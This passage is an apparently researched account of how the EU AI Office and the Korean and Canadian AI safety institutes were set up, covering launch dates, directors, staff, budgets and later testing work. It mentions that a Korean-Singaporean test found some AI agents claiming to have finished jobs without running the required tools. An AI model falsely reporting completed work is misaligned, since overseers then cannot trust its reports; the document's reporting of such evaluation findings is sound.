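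The think tank's claim about the office's purpose was better supported. The January decision assigned the evaluation work "for the purposes of implementing and enforcing" the AI Act, whereas the British and American institutes could study risks that no law covered. The regulatory role also has advantages. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Act lets the Commission demand information from developers, evaluate their models and impose penalties.

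According to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), the Network's members did not treat the difference as an obstacle, and the office attended the San Francisco meeting.

### The vacancy in the safety unit

As evidence that the office was struggling, the Centre for Future Generations pointed out that "more than 104 days" after its launch it had no head of the safety unit and no chief scientist. The think tank gave the launch date as 24 May 2024, although its own table has 29 May. Counting 104 days from 24 May gives 5 September. None of the Commission's dates for the office is 24 May, and the choice of starting point makes a considerable difference:

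| Starting point | Days to 5 September 2024 | Days to 19 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission signs the decision, 24 January 2024 | 225 | 695 |
| Decision takes effect, 21 February | 197 | 667 |
| The think tank's launch date, 24 May | 104 | 574 |
| Commission announces the structure, 29 May | 99 | 569 |
| Units begin work, 16 June | 81 | 551 |

If the launch was the announcement of 29 May, the 104 days should be 99. For this post, 16 June is arguably the fairest date to count from, because there was no safety unit to lead before then. But the think tank was right that the post was empty. On 17 June, Agence Europe reported in *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) that the Commission had filled every senior position except those two, and that an internal source did not expect an announcement until the summer. Dragoș Tudorache, who had helped to steer the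 AI Act through the European Parliament, did not get the job, although Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) had passed on a report a few days earlier that he would.

The Commission eventually chose Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) first reported the appointment on 19 December 2025, the end date used in the table's last column. The office still had no lead scientific adviser. *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* (University of Oxford) reports that Abate, an Oxford professor, later got that post.

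The EU AI Office struggled to recruit for reasons that had little to do with the Network. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, describes salaries far below those at AI companies, a hiring process so slow that applicants took other jobs, an EU citizenship requirement, and pressure to balance nationalities. The British institute could pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It had about 250 staff by August 2025, compared with just over 125 at the AI Office, which also had many duties unrelated to safety.

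The AI Office's safety unit was working before it had a head, and had hired researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute. In July 2025 the office was one of three Network members that ran the cybersecurity tests of AI agents in the third joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). By 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, Agence Europe reported. The office took around two years to reach the size announced in May 2024.

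### What Britain and the United States brought to Seoul

Governments that already had institutes also saved announcements for the summit. On 20 May, the day before it opened, British technology secretary Michelle Donelan said that the UK institute would open its first overseas office in San Francisco that summer. The office would start with a technical team under a research director, whom the institute had yet to recruit, according to Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco*. The location was close to several leading AI companies and potential recruits. The government featured the new office on its summit page, *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), beside the agreement on the Network and the companies' safety commitments.

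Britain and Canada issued a joint ministerial statement the same day about future cooperation between their institutes (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024*, 2024). The Canadian institute had not yet opened.

On the summit's opening day, Raimondo released a strategic vision that, according to NIST, set the US institute three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to develop and spread good safety practices, and to support the organisations and coordination that the field needed. It also acknowledged that much was missing, including standard measurements for advanced AI and well-validated tests.

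The British office and the American strategy were both about future work, so neither government had to finish any hiring or research by 21 May.

### Why designation is fast

A government that designates an existing body can skip most of the steps in founding an institute. The body already has a legal basis, a budget, managers and staff, so the government mainly has to agree on the new duties and publish a notice. Preparation may take weeks, but officials choose when to publish the notice and can time it to coincide with a summit.

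Setting up a new body depends on more people than giving the role to an existing one. A parliament may have to approve funding, lawyers have to settle the body's legal form, and a candidate for director has to agree to leave their current job. The United States named a director 98 days after its pledge and secured an appropriation after 129 days. Japan took 55 days from pledge to opening, even though an existing agency hosted its institute. Korea promised an institute at the Seoul summit and opened it six months later.

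A designation date therefore shows when a government chose a body for the role, but very little about what that body could do. The Digital Trust Centre had experience testing AI before it received its new title, whereas the AI Office had a legal mandate to evaluate models well before it had enough specialists to do so. The EU's 2024 date is earlier than Singapore's, by three months if the AI Office counts from 21 February, but Singapore was the one helping to lead joint tests that November. Staff numbers and completed tests are better measures of capacity. Even a missing director does not always mean a lack of capacity, as the AI Office's cybersecurity tests in July 2025 show.

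Because governments could designate an existing body, a membership deadline is also a less plausible reason for founding a new institute in a hurry. A government that needed an institute only in name could have given the role to an existing laboratory or agency, as Singapore did, if it had a suitable one.

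## Korea: a pledge at its own summit and an opening six days after San Francisco

The Korean government set up its institute within an existing state research body, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), but gave it a new director, separate offices and its own programme of work. Singapore, by contrast, had given the role to an existing laboratory in May 2024. The Korean institute opened on 27 November, 190 days after President Yoon Suk Yeol promised it. In October the science ministry had planned to open it in November before attending the San Francisco meeting, but the director attended the meeting first and the institute opened the following week.

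### The host's promise

Korea wanted a leading role in AI diplomacy well before it announced an institute. Six days after the Bletchley summit ended, the Ministry of Science and ICT reported that Korea would host the next one, then planned as a small virtual event. The ministry's *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023) presents hosting as a way to lead global discussions of AI norms.

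Yoon co-hosted the summit. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) reminded the other leaders that he had called for new digital rules at the UN General Assembly, New York University and the Sorbonne. He praised Britain and the United States for founding institutes and said that Korea planned to launch one too, as "a node of the global network". He gave no date, budget or location.

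This pledge very probably came when it did because of the Seoul summit. Yoon was about to sign the Seoul statement, and Korea did not have an institute. Sunak had also set a precedent by announcing the British institute a week before he hosted the Bletchley summit.

The next day, 22 May, science minister Lee Jong-ho said at a press briefing after the ministers' session that the government would open the institute at ETRI, headquartered in Daejeon, according to Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). That gave the institute a legal home almost immediately, but the remaining steps took much longer.

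ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, was working towards a launch within the year when he spoke to reporters on 27 June. The institute would have its offices in Pangyo, a technology district just south of Seoul, instead of Daejeon. Bang was already looking for a director and hoped to compete with private companies for one. A day earlier the government had allowed state-funded research institutes to spend their technology royalties on salaries, and ETRI had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years. Bang named Ha Jung-woo as a candidate. Ha headed the AI Innovation Center in the cloud business of Naver, a Korean internet company. The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* reports that Naver's chief executive earned 600 million won a year before bonuses, twice as much as one of the best-paid heads of a state institute.

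Two months after the pledge, Korea had a host for the institute and a rough target date, but no settled list of functions. On 23 July, the Software Policy & Research Institute (2024) surveyed the British, American and Japanese institutes in *해외 AI안전연구소 추진 현황과 시사점* to explore possible roles for a Korean one. The researchers expected the new body to develop tests and safety technology, work on standards and policy, and cooperate with companies and foreign governments. They also wanted it to make AI safer without holding back private innovation, a theme its director later took up.

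### The plan of 18 October

The ministry, under a new minister, Yoo Sang-im, announced a much fuller plan on 18 October. Officials had visited the UK, the US and Japan to study their institutes, then worked out the Korean institute's functions with the help of advisory committees and a preparatory committee. They presented the plan to the Information and Communication Strategy Committee, a 25-member body that includes the prime minister. The committee seems to have received it for information only, since the plan it approved that day was a separate one for cloud computing.

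According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, the institute would be on the fourth floor of a research centre in Pangyo and have three divisions, for safety policy, evaluation and technology. It would start with 10 people from ETRI and some staff seconded from other organisations. About 20 more would join after 2025. The ministry wanted the institute to become a hub for AI safety representing the Asia-Pacific region, improve the scientific understanding of AI safety, develop safety policy and help Korean AI companies make their products safe. Recruitment of the director was still under way.

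Under the plan, the institute would launch and then attend the Network's San Francisco meeting on 20 and 21 November to discuss synthetic content, the evaluation of foundation models and risk assessment. The institute, which calls itself Korea AISI in English, later listed the same three subjects as the Network's work tracks, so the ministry evidently knew the agenda in some detail a month in advance.

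Between late June and 18 October, Korea's target for opening its institute narrowed from some time in 2024 to November. The Americans announced the dates of the San Francisco meeting during that period, on 18 September. If Korean officials had at first expected the meeting in October, as AISI Japan did, their original target did not commit them to opening in time. The October plan, as reported, did commit them to that. It appeared 30 days after the American announcement.

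This is good circumstantial evidence that the ministry timed the opening to fit the meeting once it knew the dates, but it isn't proof. The ministry said the institute would attend the meeting after opening, but didn't say it chose November for that purpose. November also suited the government because Yoon reached the halfway point of his term that month, and the ministry included the opening in its review of achievements and plans.

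The planned order of events is also somewhat uncertain, because it depends on the phrase "After its launch" in an English translation of a Korean newspaper report. Korean has one common word for founding an organisation (*chulbeom*) and another for opening an office (*gaeso*), and a translator could render either as "launch". If officials meant founding, they may have regarded the institute as launched once it had a director. The month is much clearer, because the same report says several times that the institute would open in November.

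### A director first, a ceremony later

On 12 November, the day Canada launched its institute, the ministry appointed Kim Myuhng-joo as director. Kim was a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University and a specialist in AI ethics. The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* gives his term as three years from that day. The ministry expected him to lead Korea's part in international cooperation on AI safety, according to the summary of its statement in MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024).

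The appointment came 138 days after Bang discussed candidates in public and eight days before the San Francisco meeting. Korea could have sent an official from the ministry or ETRI instead of a director, because the organisers accepted experts from an "equivalent" office. The late appointment therefore fits well with a goal of having the director attend.

By then the ministry had probably decided to hold the ceremony after the meeting. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT "Establishing National AI Strategy* reported that Yoo gave a press briefing on 15 November about the government's record in science and technology, and that the ministry's account of its plans two days later included an opening on 27 November. The ministry had therefore announced the reversal before the meeting began, rather than delaying the ceremony at the last minute while the director was abroad.

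Coverage of Yoo's briefing and of the ceremony includes no official reason for the change. The most likely cause is that the search for a director took so long. Kim had only five working days between his appointment and the first day of the San Francisco meeting. Under the original plan, he would have had to open the institute in that time, as well as prepare for the meeting and travel to it. The ministry could have held a small ceremony that week, but it wanted a large one, with a consortium of companies and universities signing an agreement on the same day.

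Korea lost very little by going to San Francisco before its institute opened, since it was already a full member of the Network. *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (The Korea Times, 2024) reported that Kim discussed with European officials how Korean companies that followed Korea's AI law might gain exemptions from some European requirements. Korea also decided to join Japan and Singapore in studying why AI systems answer the same question differently in different languages and cultural settings.

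The ceremony in Pangyo was mainly a domestic event. Representatives of 24 companies, universities and research bodies, including the technology companies Naver, Kakao and KT and Seoul National University, signed a memorandum to cooperate with the institute on policy, evaluation and research. More than 40 people from industry, academia and research attended, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. Kim promised to support Korean companies and said the institute would not be a regulator. The ministry called the institute a follow-up to the Seoul summit and a participant in the Network.

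The institute's beginning could also be dated to 12 November, when its director took office. Korea AISI gives only "November 2024" as the date of its establishment. If the earlier date is used, Korea had an institute before the San Francisco meeting, at least in the sense of a director with an official title. But the offices had not yet opened, there had been no ceremony, and the ministry treated 27 November as the opening.

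### What was ready on 27 November

The Asia Business Daily reported that the institute had eight staff from ETRI at the opening, two fewer than planned in October. The number was to rise to 18 by January and eventually to about 30. The British institute had about 130 staff and reportedly paid some of them as much as 200 million won a year. The newspaper attributed some of the Korean institute's limitations to its position inside ETRI.

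The director said on opening day that the government had set aside money for work on deepfakes in 2025 and that the institute would carry out safety evaluations in that area. At the San Francisco meeting, Korea had also pledged research money through the institute's programme. Neither was a budget for the whole institute, and The Asia Business Daily's reports on the October plan and the opening do not give one.

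The institute had no law of its own either. The AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, was still before the National Assembly. Kim hoped it would pass and eventually be compatible with the EU's AI Act. The Assembly passed it on 26 December, 29 days after the ceremony. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed the institute and the National AI Committee among the bodies the Act provides for. The Act also supports the AI industry, for example with research funding, training data and data centres. It sets rules for generative AI and for "high-impact" systems, meaning those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Companies had about a year to prepare before it took effect in January 2026.

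By 27 November, Korea therefore had a host organisation, a director, offices and an outline of the work, but it still lacked most of the staff and a specific legal basis. Opening before the middle of the month would have been difficult because the director had not yet taken office. Domestic readiness doesn't explain why the ministry opened the institute two weeks later, since by January it could have had more than twice as many ETRI staff and a law that mentioned the institute. The ministry evidently wanted to open it in 2024, as Bang had promised in June, even without the extra staff and the law.

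### Why the meeting was a target and not a deadline

The order of events makes a membership deadline very unlikely. The ministry knew before the meeting that the institute would open afterwards, but it still announced the date and sent its director to San Francisco. A ceremony is the easiest part of a launch to bring forward. If officials had believed that Korea's membership depended on an open institute, they could have held the ceremony in Pangyo on 18 or 19 November and invited the consortium later.

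The deadline explanation is more plausible for the director than for the building. Officials might have thought they needed a director in office by the San Francisco meeting, and the appointment eight days beforehand is consistent with that. But neither the American invitation nor the Network's mission statement set such a condition, and Korean officials did not publicly mention one. A wish to be represented by someone with the right title explains the appointment just as well.

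There is stronger evidence that the ministry aimed to have the institute attend the San Francisco meeting. It named the meeting in its plan, chose a month that allowed the institute to attend and appointed a director in time. The target was flexible, however, and when the search for a director left too little time for everything, the ministry went ahead with the trip and postponed the opening ceremony.

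Hosting the Seoul summit gave Korea its own reason to keep the pledge. Yoon had promised an institute that would be part of the global network, and he had done so in front of the governments that would attend the San Francisco meeting. Arriving there six months later without even a director would have been more awkward for Korea than for a country that had only signed the statement. This is an inference, as no Korean official cited embarrassment as a reason. The same motive would also explain why, when the institute opened in Pangyo a few days after the Network's first meeting, the ministry traced it back to the Seoul summit. The summit alone can't explain the choice of November, because Yoon had not set a date.

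### The institute's first two years

The institute began testing models within about two months of its opening ceremony, which was quick for such a small organisation. In May 2026 it published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had evaluated between January 2025 and April 2026, according to Lee Na-yeon's ZDNet Korea article *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026). The list included the models' names and the types of test but no detailed results, so the quality of the evaluations is difficult to judge.

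This secrecy contributed to doubts about what the institute was achieving. People in the industry suspected that it was reluctant to reveal how far Korean models, including those from a ministry programme, were behind foreign ones. The main exception to the secrecy was the evaluation of Kakao's Kanana model, which the institute and Korea's telecommunications standards association had presented as the country's first AI safety evaluation.

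The institute published its first detailed report on 15 June 2026. It and its Singaporean counterpart had tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information while following ordinary instructions. Agents that were good at completing tasks did not necessarily handle data safely, and some claimed to have finished a job without running the tools it required. The two institutes withheld the models' names. The Korean institute's director said future results would be public as far as possible unless the company concerned refused.

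The Korean institute also worked outside the Network. *Putting Research into Policy Action*, published in December 2025 by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes the think tank's joint research with the Korean institute on AI risks. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (Jung Hyun-jung, 2026), an ETNews feature based on a visit to the Korean institute's offices, reports that its work included testing Korean and foreign models for cybersecurity and national security risks and for dangerous behaviour by autonomous agents.

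Korea has also made agreements with three leading American developers. The science ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and another with Anthropic in June, while the institute signed its own with OpenAI. These covered subjects such as testing methods, Korean-language safety and cyber risks. But in November 2026 the director told Kim Dong-won (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that securing the right to examine models before release was still a major unfinished task. Companies do not open their models just because the institute wants to test them, and he wanted to secure access through diplomacy and legislation.

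Resources are another constraint. In September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon, a member of the National Assembly, obtained figures from the ministry and the institute and compared them with those of three other countries. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국*, reported them together with staff numbers that the British institute had published:

| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget, in won |
|---|---|---|---|
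| Korea | 7 in the evaluation office, 6 of them technical | Not given | 8.9 billion |
| United States | 34 | 80 | About 23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, about 200 in the long term | More than 80 billion, with a supplementary budget |
| United Kingdom | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | Not given | About 121.6 billion |

The staff figures are not directly comparable because the Korean number covers one office and the British number covers the whole institute. Still, six people is very few for an office that has to test models for cyberattacks, biological risks and ways around their safeguards. They had five servers with graphics processors, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee's office argued that this was too little to test the largest models thoroughly. The budgets are easier to compare, and Britain's was nearly 14 times as large as Korea's.

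The government was still spending far more on developing AI than on making it safe. For 2027, the science ministry planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to one according to Park Jong-jin (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데*. The smaller figure covers the ministry's safety spending in general, so the institute's share could be lower.

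The AI Basic Act has not made the institute independent. In September 2026 the institute was still part of ETRI, and Lee Jeong-heon wanted to amend the Act to give it control over its own budget and appointments. ETRI had provided a legal home and the first staff, which made it much easier to open in November 2024. By 2026, critics thought this arrangement made it harder to recruit specialists and conduct independent evaluations.

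Members of the Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act in the six weeks to 3 August 2026, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. One would let the government designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, and another would require companies to set limits on what AI agents may do. Others concerned the labelling of AI-generated content and the use of AI in managing workers.

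Two sets of changes that did go through addressed other issues. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) describes amendments in force from 21 July that direct public bodies to consider AI products first and provide support for people at a disadvantage in using AI. An amendment reported in October in Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) requires publicly funded projects to share their training data through a national platform.

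On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee decided that the government should generally amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. Defence and national security, which the Act does not cover, would get separate legislation (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*). This preference for amendments makes an amendment the natural way to give the institute more independence, if the government wants to. Ha Jung-woo, whom Bang had named in June 2024 as a possible director, led the meeting as the committee's vice-chair.

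The institute has kept its original name, unlike its British and American counterparts, and it still cannot approve models or stop their release. Its director sees its role as providing evidence that companies and the government can act on, but by its second anniversary he also wanted it to deal more directly with the public. In November 2026 the ministry and the institute recruited 80 volunteers to report AI errors and risks, which the institute would check and pass on to companies. The institute also planned to open a website where people harmed by AI could ask for help, as early as the start of 2027, and had asked the government for an isolated testing facility that Korean companies could share.

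## Canada: money in April and a launch eight days before San Francisco

On 7 April 2024, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced Canada's institute and C$50 million to fund it. Leaders signed the Seoul statement 44 days later, so the summit can't explain the decision to create the institute. Innovation minister François-Philippe Champagne launched it in Montréal on 12 November, eight days before the Network first met in San Francisco. That meeting may explain the launch date. Korea's science ministry had announced a plan that mentioned the meeting, but no similar Canadian plan is public, so the evidence for a Canadian connection is circumstantial.

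### From Bletchley to the April budget

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Champagne showed interest in an AI safety institute. He told The Logic, a Canadian business news site, that his office was exploring one, along with more computing power for Canadian companies and researchers. Yoshua Bengio, the Montréal computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, quickly supported the idea (Hemmadi, 2024, *Federal budget to pump $2B into AI compute*).

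In January 2024 Champagne was still working out what form the institute should take. The Logic's *Canada and U.K. are allies not rivals on AI*, which covered a visit by the British technology secretary, quotes him saying that the model "makes a lot of sense" but that Canada had to see what it could contribute and how to organise it. The government was officially still undecided on 2 April, when *U.S., U.K. AI Safety Institutes to jointly develop tests* (Hemmadi, 2024) described it as considering an institute. Trudeau made his announcement five days later, so ministers had probably already decided in private.

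Trudeau spoke in Montréal, on a tour to preview the coming budget's main proposals. The AI measures totaled C$2.4 billion, including C$2 billion for computing power, C$200 million to help businesses adopt AI, and C$50 million, about 2% of the total, for the institute. The government said it was following Britain and the United States, and that the institute would study the harm "advanced or nefarious" AI systems might do.

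The budget of 16 April allocated an average of C$10 million a year over five years. The government planned to consult interested groups and international partners before settling the institute's design, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute establishment as part of Budget Bill 2024*. The budget bill became law on 20 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Act to implement certain provisions of the budget (Bill C-69)* records. Canada then had the money for an institute and a ministry to run it, but had not announced a launch date.

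The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) dates the two countries' agreement on AI safety research to 20 May, the day before the Seoul summit and months before Canada launched its institute. Under the terms in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the British institute would share its priority access to a national computing facility with the Canadian one, and the two governments would arrange staff exchanges. They expected more details about the Canadian institute "over the coming months". Canada therefore went to Seoul with a funded pledge and a partner, more than Korea, the host, had at the time.

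### What was ready on 12 November

The Canadian institute is a small office, and most of its research is done elsewhere. The office is part of Champagne's ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Its staff oversee the research agenda and deal with other governments.

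Two existing organisations carry out the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which already ran the national AI strategy, funds projects scientists propose. The National Research Council, a federal research body, runs projects the government chooses, such as work on cybersecurity or joint work with institutes abroad. In *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, Da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024) expected some of the Council's work to be classified.

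This arrangement resembles Singapore's designation of an existing laboratory, except that Canada also created a new office. The arrangement made an early launch easier because the government did not have to build a laboratory or recruit a large research staff first.

The government assigned C$27 million of the C$50 million budget to CIFAR. *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that part of this money would help the country's three national AI institutes (the Vector Institute in Toronto, Mila in Montréal and Amii in Edmonton) hire scientists for safety work.

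Much of the rest was unfinished:

| Part of the institute | On 12 November 2024 | Settled by |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | C$50 million over five years | 20 June 2024 |
| Legal home | An office in ISED | 12 November 2024 |
| Director | Not named in the launch release | No public date |
| Agreement with CIFAR | Planned, with the sum decided | 4 June 2025 at the latest |
| Agreement with the National Research Council | Planned | December 2025 at the latest |
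| Council to guide CIFAR's programme | Three seats advertised | 3 February 2025 |
| Risks to test for | Undecided | No public date |
| First CIFAR projects | None | 4 June 2025 |

The most serious gap was in the testing plans. On launch day a senior official, speaking anonymously, told Hemmadi that the government had not yet decided which risks the institute would check for, or whether it would try to assess models before release. Testing was part of the institute's mandate, and both decisions would affect what kind of specialists and access it needed.

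It is unclear when the institute got a director, or whether anyone holds that title. The launch release, ISED's later briefing notes and the Canadian AI Safety Institute's own web page do not name one. Elissa Strome runs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, and the Government of Canada (2025) still gave her that title in July 2025. She could easily be mistaken for the institute's head because she often speaks publicly about the research programme.

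The signing dates of the two funding agreements are not public either. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing to help ministers answer questions in Parliament, described both in the future tense on 25 November, thirteen days after the launch. The wording suggests that neither was yet in operation, although officials could already have signed one or both. CIFAR must have had its agreement by 4 June 2025, when it announced its first grants. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes both agreements as in operation. That note is dated 15 September, but officials evidently revised it later, since it mentions projects launched in November.

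Brooks (2024) reports in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* that CIFAR would take its first research priorities from Bengio's international report. But people with an interest in the institute wanted different things from it. Melika Carroll of Cohere, a Toronto AI company, wanted tests to cover what customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias, because start-ups spend time and money on testing. Strome planned to study bias and AI-generated disinformation, though she said the institute "can't ignore" existential risks. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued that the most severe global risks should come first, including loss of control over advanced AI. They also wanted research on governance, such as who should decide whether developers may build systems with dangerous capabilities.

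When the institute launched on 12 November, it had a budget, a home and research partners, but no announced director, testing plan or projects. The launch came 210 days after the budget, and CIFAR awarded its first grants 204 days after the launch. Because the last of what was missing came months later, readiness does not explain why the government chose that week.

### Consultation, the G7 presidency and the stalled AI bill

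The consultation promised in the budget may have delayed the launch until November. ISED consulted more than 1,000 participants, including CIFAR and the national AI institutes, from 26 June to 6 September 2024, but its *Consultations on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Compute* shows that the purpose was to design the programmes for computing power. The ministry may have discussed the safety institute with the same organisations at the same time, but there is no published report of such talks. In the note of 25 November, after the launch, officials wrote that the institute still intended to consult a range of interested groups as it developed its research priorities.

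The computing programme is a useful comparison because it came from the same budget and ministry, and no Network meeting depended on it. The government launched its computing strategy in December 2024, about eight months after the budget, while the institute took just under seven. A launch in late 2024 was therefore close to the ministry's normal pace, and the San Francisco meeting may have brought it forward by only a few weeks. The comparison is imperfect, since the computing programme had 40 times as much money and a formal consultation. A small office might have been ready sooner, in which case the ministry could have delayed the launch until November.

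Canada's presidency of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, was another possible target and would begin in January 2025. In *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI*, Cass-Beggs (2024) urged the government in April to set up the institute as soon as possible, partly to help it prepare to lead the group. He also wanted a second government body to turn the institute's research into policy.

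There is little evidence that ministers shared this reasoning. The launch release mentions the G7 only in statistics about Canada's AI researchers and companies, and the note of 25 November doesn't mention it. Canada's main AI priority during the presidency turned out to be wider adoption of the technology, according to ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a briefing for the minister, but Mark Carney had replaced Trudeau as prime minister by then and could have changed the plan. Even if Trudeau's government had the G7 in mind, any launch before January would have served the purpose, so the presidency might explain why the institute opened in 2024 but not why it opened on 12 November.

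Domestic politics may also have made the government want a visible result. Its main attempt to regulate AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, was part of a larger 2022 bill, C-27, and would have set rules for "high-impact" AI systems. Trudeau announced the institute the day before the House of Commons industry committee was due to begin going through the bill clause by clause. At the time, the government planned to spend C$5.1 million on a commissioner's office to enforce the Act. Seven months later, the bill was still stuck in committee.

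Launching the institute was much easier than passing the bill because it needed no further vote in Parliament, and Champagne could announce it himself. The government had otherwise relied on a voluntary code of conduct for companies, introduced in September 2023. With the bill stalled, the institute gave ministers something new to announce on AI safety.

But the stalled bill is a weak explanation for the timing. Ministers had decided on the institute while the bill was still moving forward, and by November they had not publicly given up on the bill. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024) of 1 November, on the voluntary code, still refers to the period before the Act becomes law. The launch release presents the institute, the code and the proposed Act as parts of one strategy. The bill had also been stuck for long enough that a government looking for good news could just as easily have launched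 the institute in September or October.

The Act died in January 2025, when the government prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and all unfinished bills, as Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies*, reports. The institute survived because its money came from the budget and its office was part of a ministry. (The same article says the government launched the institute "last month", meaning February 2025. That is a mistake, perhaps a confusion with the safety advisory group launched that month.)

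### The connection with San Francisco

The San Francisco meeting fits the launch date more closely than any of these explanations. According to the launch release, the institute will work with its counterparts in the Network, "which will convene for the first time later this month in San Francisco". Hemmadi's report on the launch and the briefing note of 25 November also mention the meeting. But all three mention it only when describing the Network, and none gives it as a reason for the date.

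ISED's *Minister Champagne to announce the launch* (2024), issued to the press the day before the launch, traces the institute to the April budget and does not mention the San Francisco meeting. The launch release also refers to the budget and to the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley, but not to the Seoul summit. Korea's science ministry, by contrast, presented its institute as a follow-up to Seoul.

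Earlier official papers are no more helpful. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024) of 20 September, on AI policy in general, lists the institute among the budget's measures but gives no launch date. It names many of the international groups in which Canada discusses AI, including the G7, the G20 and UNESCO, but leaves out the Network, although the United States had announced the San Francisco dates two days earlier. The note of 1 November, 11 days before the launch, does not mention the institute. These omissions are weak evidence against a connection, because officials write such notes to defend policies in Parliament and need not include plans for a ceremony.

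Testimony to Parliament has not settled the question either. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, an official told a committee that the institute would help researchers understand how advanced systems behave and help developers test them for weaknesses, but the official's answer did not cover the launch date. The best evidence would be the memo in which officials proposed a date to Champagne, or emails about planning the event. The ministry could release such papers under Canada's access-to-information law, but none that explains the date has become public.

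There is reasonably good circumstantial evidence that Canada timed the launch for the San Francisco meeting. According to the briefing note of 25 November, its institute helped to lead the discussions on synthetic content there. The anonymous official told Hemmadi that the institutes would use the meeting, and the Paris summit in February, to discuss how to work together. The government therefore had an obvious reason to give its delegates an institute to represent. It also launched the institute before announcing a director or deciding what to test, as one would expect if it had to launch by a certain week.

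The timing could be a coincidence, but that is not very likely. A date picked at random between the American announcement on 18 September and the end of the year would have had about a one in 13 chance of falling in the eight days before the meeting. Ministers don't choose dates at random, though, and that week could have been convenient for an ordinary reason such as Champagne's schedule.

None of this suggests a membership deadline. The United States had already listed Canada as a member in September, and the institute's web page calls Canada a founding member of the Network as of the Seoul summit in May, almost six months before the launch. ISED evidently did not think Canada had to open an institute first to be a member.

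Most plausibly, the budget and the ministry's normal pace made a launch in late 2024 likely, and the San Francisco meeting then helped determine the week. The first claim is well documented. The second is an inference from the timing, Canada's role at the meeting and the state of the institute, and a planning memo could disprove it.

### The institute's record to late 2026

The institute filled some of its gaps in early 2025. In January its research programme chose its first subjects, which included ways to identify AI-generated content, the use of synthetic data to train language models, and privacy in health care (Hemmadi, 2025). CIFAR (2025) announced the members of the programme's council on 3 February. The government also set up a group of outside experts, led by Bengio, to help the institute choose research priorities, according to ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*.

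Carney became prime minister in March 2025 and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI. By June the government was planning to emphasise AI's economic potential at the G7 summit, according to CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025). A longer version of the story, published by iNFOnews under the same title, reports that Catherine Régis, a co-director of the CIFAR programme, was worried by the shift away from safety but thought Canada could still use its research strength as soft power.

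The institute kept its funding and its name. CIFAR announced the first ten projects on 4 June 2025, each with C$100,000 for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Bengio led one of them, on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. In November 2025 CIFAR began two longer collaborations, one on fake content in the justice system and the other on AI systems that treat speakers of some dialects unfairly.

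The National Research Council's stream had started 13 projects by the end of 2025, including work on detecting deepfakes, making robots safer, assessing the risks of autonomous AI agents, and developing evaluations for AI models. The ministry's briefings list these subjects but give few results, so it is hard to judge how much testing the institute itself had done.

More of the institute's international work is public. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the institute and its partners published model test results and an inventory of risk-assessment tools. It hosted the Network's meeting in Vancouver that July and published a research agenda on synthetic content, a subject on which it led the Network's work with Australia. It also contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to an exercise led by Singapore and Britain.

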